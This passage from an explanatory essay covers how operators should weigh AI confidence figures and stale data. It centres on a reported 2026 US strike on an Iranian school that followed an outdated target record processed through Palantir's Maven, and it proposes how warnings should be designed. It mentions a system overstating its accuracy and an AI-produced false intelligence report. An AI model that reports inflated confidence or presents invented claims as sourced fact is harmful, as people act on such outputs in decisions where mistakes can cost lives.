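| The system states 70% and is right 70% of the time | Stay at base: 0 | Stay at base: 0 | Send: +2.5 |
| The system states 90% and is right 52% of the time | Stay at base: 0 | Send: −2 | Stay at base: 0 |
| The system states 50% and is right 50% of the time, and staying at base scores −6 | Stay at base: −6 | Stay at base: −6 | Send: −2.5 |

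The third rule does best here because the table assumes accurate validation, which is hard to achieve. Outages are rare, and operators can't tell from a record of ten correct forecasts in 20 whether the true rate is above 60%, the helicopter's usual break-even point. The records are also biased towards boats that someone found.

Validation under average conditions doesn't help operators much either when conditions are poor. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven, an American military system that identifies objects in images, was right about 60% of the time overall, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, it was right less than 30% of the time. An analyst who relied on the overall figure in bad weather would have greatly overestimated the system's accuracy. These figures may not describe the current version.

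The third rule is still the best default, but the coordinator should depart from it when she has evidence the system doesn't have, such as a fisherman's sighting. If nobody has checked the system's accuracy during outages, she can still use the facts in its message, such as the boat's last position and the farthest it could have gone, but should give its percentage little weight.

Staff can test in advance whether a system accounts for the age of its data by entering the same position twice, once as an hour old and once as four hours old. If neither the search area nor the percentage changes, the system does not account for age, and the service needs to measure a correction.

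### The strike on the school in Minab

Caution should be easier when operators are deciding whether to bomb a building, because the building won't move while someone takes a new photograph. Waiting also matters because nobody can undo a strike on the wrong building.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), which carries Bloomberg's reporting, puts the death toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Straight Arrow News reports that Iranian state media gave a toll of at least 168 children and 14 teachers, while Amnesty International gave 156 people, including 120 children.

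The cause was stale data, not a failed link. The planners could have asked for a new image at any time, unlike the coordinator when her satellite link is down.

The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the elite wing of Iran's military. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The American target record still described the site as a military facility.

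The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that at least one analyst had noticed changes to the building and recorded them in 2019, but in a software tool not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several more times in later years, but nobody updated the official database. Anyone who opened the target record would have seen no sign of the analyst's remark.

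The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on people entering information by hand. Its replacement is years behind schedule. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, updating several thousand old records took more than a year.

Much of the intelligence behind the first day's targets in Iran was over ten years old, according to a CNN report of 7 July that Aydogan (2026) summarises. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first and left fixed ones until last. That order makes some sense, because a missile launcher can move within the hour, but slow changes at fixed sites add up over the years. If one fixed site in a hundred changed its use each year, almost 10% would have changed after ten years, and a list of 300 such sites would contain nearly 30 errors.

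Three people familiar with the decisions told CNN that messages in the military's target-development system marked some intelligence as years old and in need of checking. According to Sofokleous10's *CNN* (2026), a Greek summary of the report, a senior officer had to approve such a site before anyone could add it to the strike list. Senior commanders gave that approval. In a later CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, Cohen writes that two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason and believed the decision contributed directly to the strike.

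The commanders were under great pressure because the Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming assault. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces quickly, and delaying the whole attack could have given them time to respond. But the commanders could have left one doubtful building off the list without delaying the rest. If hundreds of records had the same warning, leaving them all out would have been a much harder decision.

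### The safeguard that staff thought they had

Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, relied too heavily on the AI in the Maven Smart System and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. It isn't clear why they expected this. Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 sources of data to help plan operations, and it had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes.

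A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the mistake. Two people familiar with its contracts said the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of such tools often come to expect things the contract doesn't promise.

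The staff had wrongly taken the lack of a warning to mean that the records were current. Software that doesn't check for outdated records gives no warning when it uses one. FirstEnergy's operators made a similar mistake in 2003, when they took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was stable. Probasco and colleagues had warned that operators tend to use a system for untested tasks unless its limits are clear. Central Command's staff could have tested Maven before the war by entering a few records they knew were outdated.

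The later human reviews didn't catch the error either. According to The New Indian Express, officials said confidence in the military label stayed high as the target passed through several reviews. If five reviewers each catch 80% of errors independently, they will all miss a given error about once in 3,000 cases. But if all five rely on the same wrong record, they are likely to all miss the error it causes. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images.

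This is hard to reconcile with CNN's report that the system had warned about old data. One explanation is that the commanders saw the warning when they approved the site, but the later reviewers saw only an approved target. Nobody has confirmed this publicly.

Two other checks might have helped. Central Command had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. The review was optional, and officials don't know whether it would have caught the mistake. A commander can also order *target vetting*, in which officials examine new images and any disagreement about what a target is. Central Command vetted targets before the attack, but according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, it is unclear whether anyone started this optional process.

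The school went into Maven with its old label, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's language model Claude was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. Semafor's sources blame people rather than the AI, and no published report shows that AI chose the school independently. On the available evidence, the software helped move a wrong record quickly through a process in which people made the final decisions.

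Almost all of this comes from officials who spoke anonymously. The Pentagon's investigator submitted a report in April, but the Pentagon had not published it by 21 September 2026, and its spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation. That month a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. The mission's report isn't binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

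Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies.

A second case from the same war involved a false report instead of an old record. In spring 2026 an intelligence report produced with AI circulated in the American military, falsely claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes how the military began to make plans in response. Checking the report's date would not have revealed the error. If an AI-assisted report arrives in the same format as any other, readers also need to see which statements came from a source and which came from a model.

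### What a warning needs to change a decision

At Minab, the warnings didn't stop the strike, and the analyst's remark never reached the people who planned it. To affect a decision, a warning has to appear with the recommendation, identify the doubtful fact and require a response. But warnings take time to deal with, and people who see too many false alarms stop responding to them (*alarm fatigue*). People can also use a warning to shift blame onto whoever saw it last.

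If the analyst's remark had been attached to the recommendation, everyone who reviewed the target would have seen it. When a link is failing, the system should send the warning in the same packet as the advice, because otherwise the advice may arrive without it. A short warning takes almost no time to send, but reviewers may learn to ignore it if they all see the same one on every screen. The software should therefore remove the warning once someone has resolved it, and show later reviewers who did so and with what evidence.

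Passing a warning along can also let everyone who handled it earlier claim to have done their duty. To prevent this, the warning should assign responsibility for resolving it to a named person who can order a new image. The last officer before launch is usually too late in the process to order one.

A warning saves time when it names the doubtful fact. A reviewer who sees only "This record may be out of date" has to search the whole file. If the warning reads "Listed as a military facility. Image from 2016 shows a fence and a separate entrance", she knows what to check. Suppose 600 target records are old and a full review of each takes 20 minutes, for a total of 200 hours. If naming the fact to check cuts each review to five minutes, the total falls to 50 hours.

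Alarm fatigue is harder to avoid. Suppose 60 of those 600 sites have changed their use. If the system flags every old record, nine warnings in ten will be false alarms, and an officer who approves everything will usually be right. Suppose the system instead flags only records that conflict with newer evidence, and 40 of its 80 warnings are correct. Officers then have good reason to take each warning seriously, but the other 20 changed sites get no warning because nobody has photographed them lately. A sensible compromise is to flag conflicts everywhere, and age alone only where a mistake would do the most harm, such as at buildings close to homes.

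A specific warning also makes it harder for its author to shift blame, because a claim about a particular fence can be wrong. The phrase "may be out of date" is true of almost any record and mainly protects the person who wrote the warning.

Requiring an answer would not have been enough on its own, because the warnings about Iranian targets already required a senior officer's approval, which an officer can give without learning anything new about the site. A better question would be "What evidence shows that this building is still in military use, and what date is that evidence from?" If nobody can answer, the site should stay off the list unless a commander accepts the risk in writing, with a reason that later reviewers can see. A commander in a hurry could still sign, so this might not have saved the school.

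This takes the most time of the three. An officer who answers 600 such questions in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each, so the service should limit them to decisions that could cause serious and irreversible harm.

The default action when nobody answers must also depend on the decision. A building should stay off a strike list while a question about it is unanswered, but a rescue helicopter shouldn't wait for an answer while two people are freezing. Message no. 14 therefore includes a question about the mast and an instruction for the coordinator to send the helicopter if nobody has answered by 14:10.

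An operator can fairly be held responsible for her answer only if she had the time and means to check and the authority to refuse. Otherwise, her approval is recorded without a real check, much as Longo warned about prompts that demonstrate control only on paper. The log should therefore record her choice, how long she had to make it, what she could see and how many other warnings she faced.

The organisation also has to find out which overridden warnings were right. If commanders override 95% of warnings, most may be false alarms, or the commanders may be ignoring good ones. Only later checks of the sites can show which. Cohen's sources said that after Minab, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from their interviews, while commanders who could have used the findings were still launching strikes.
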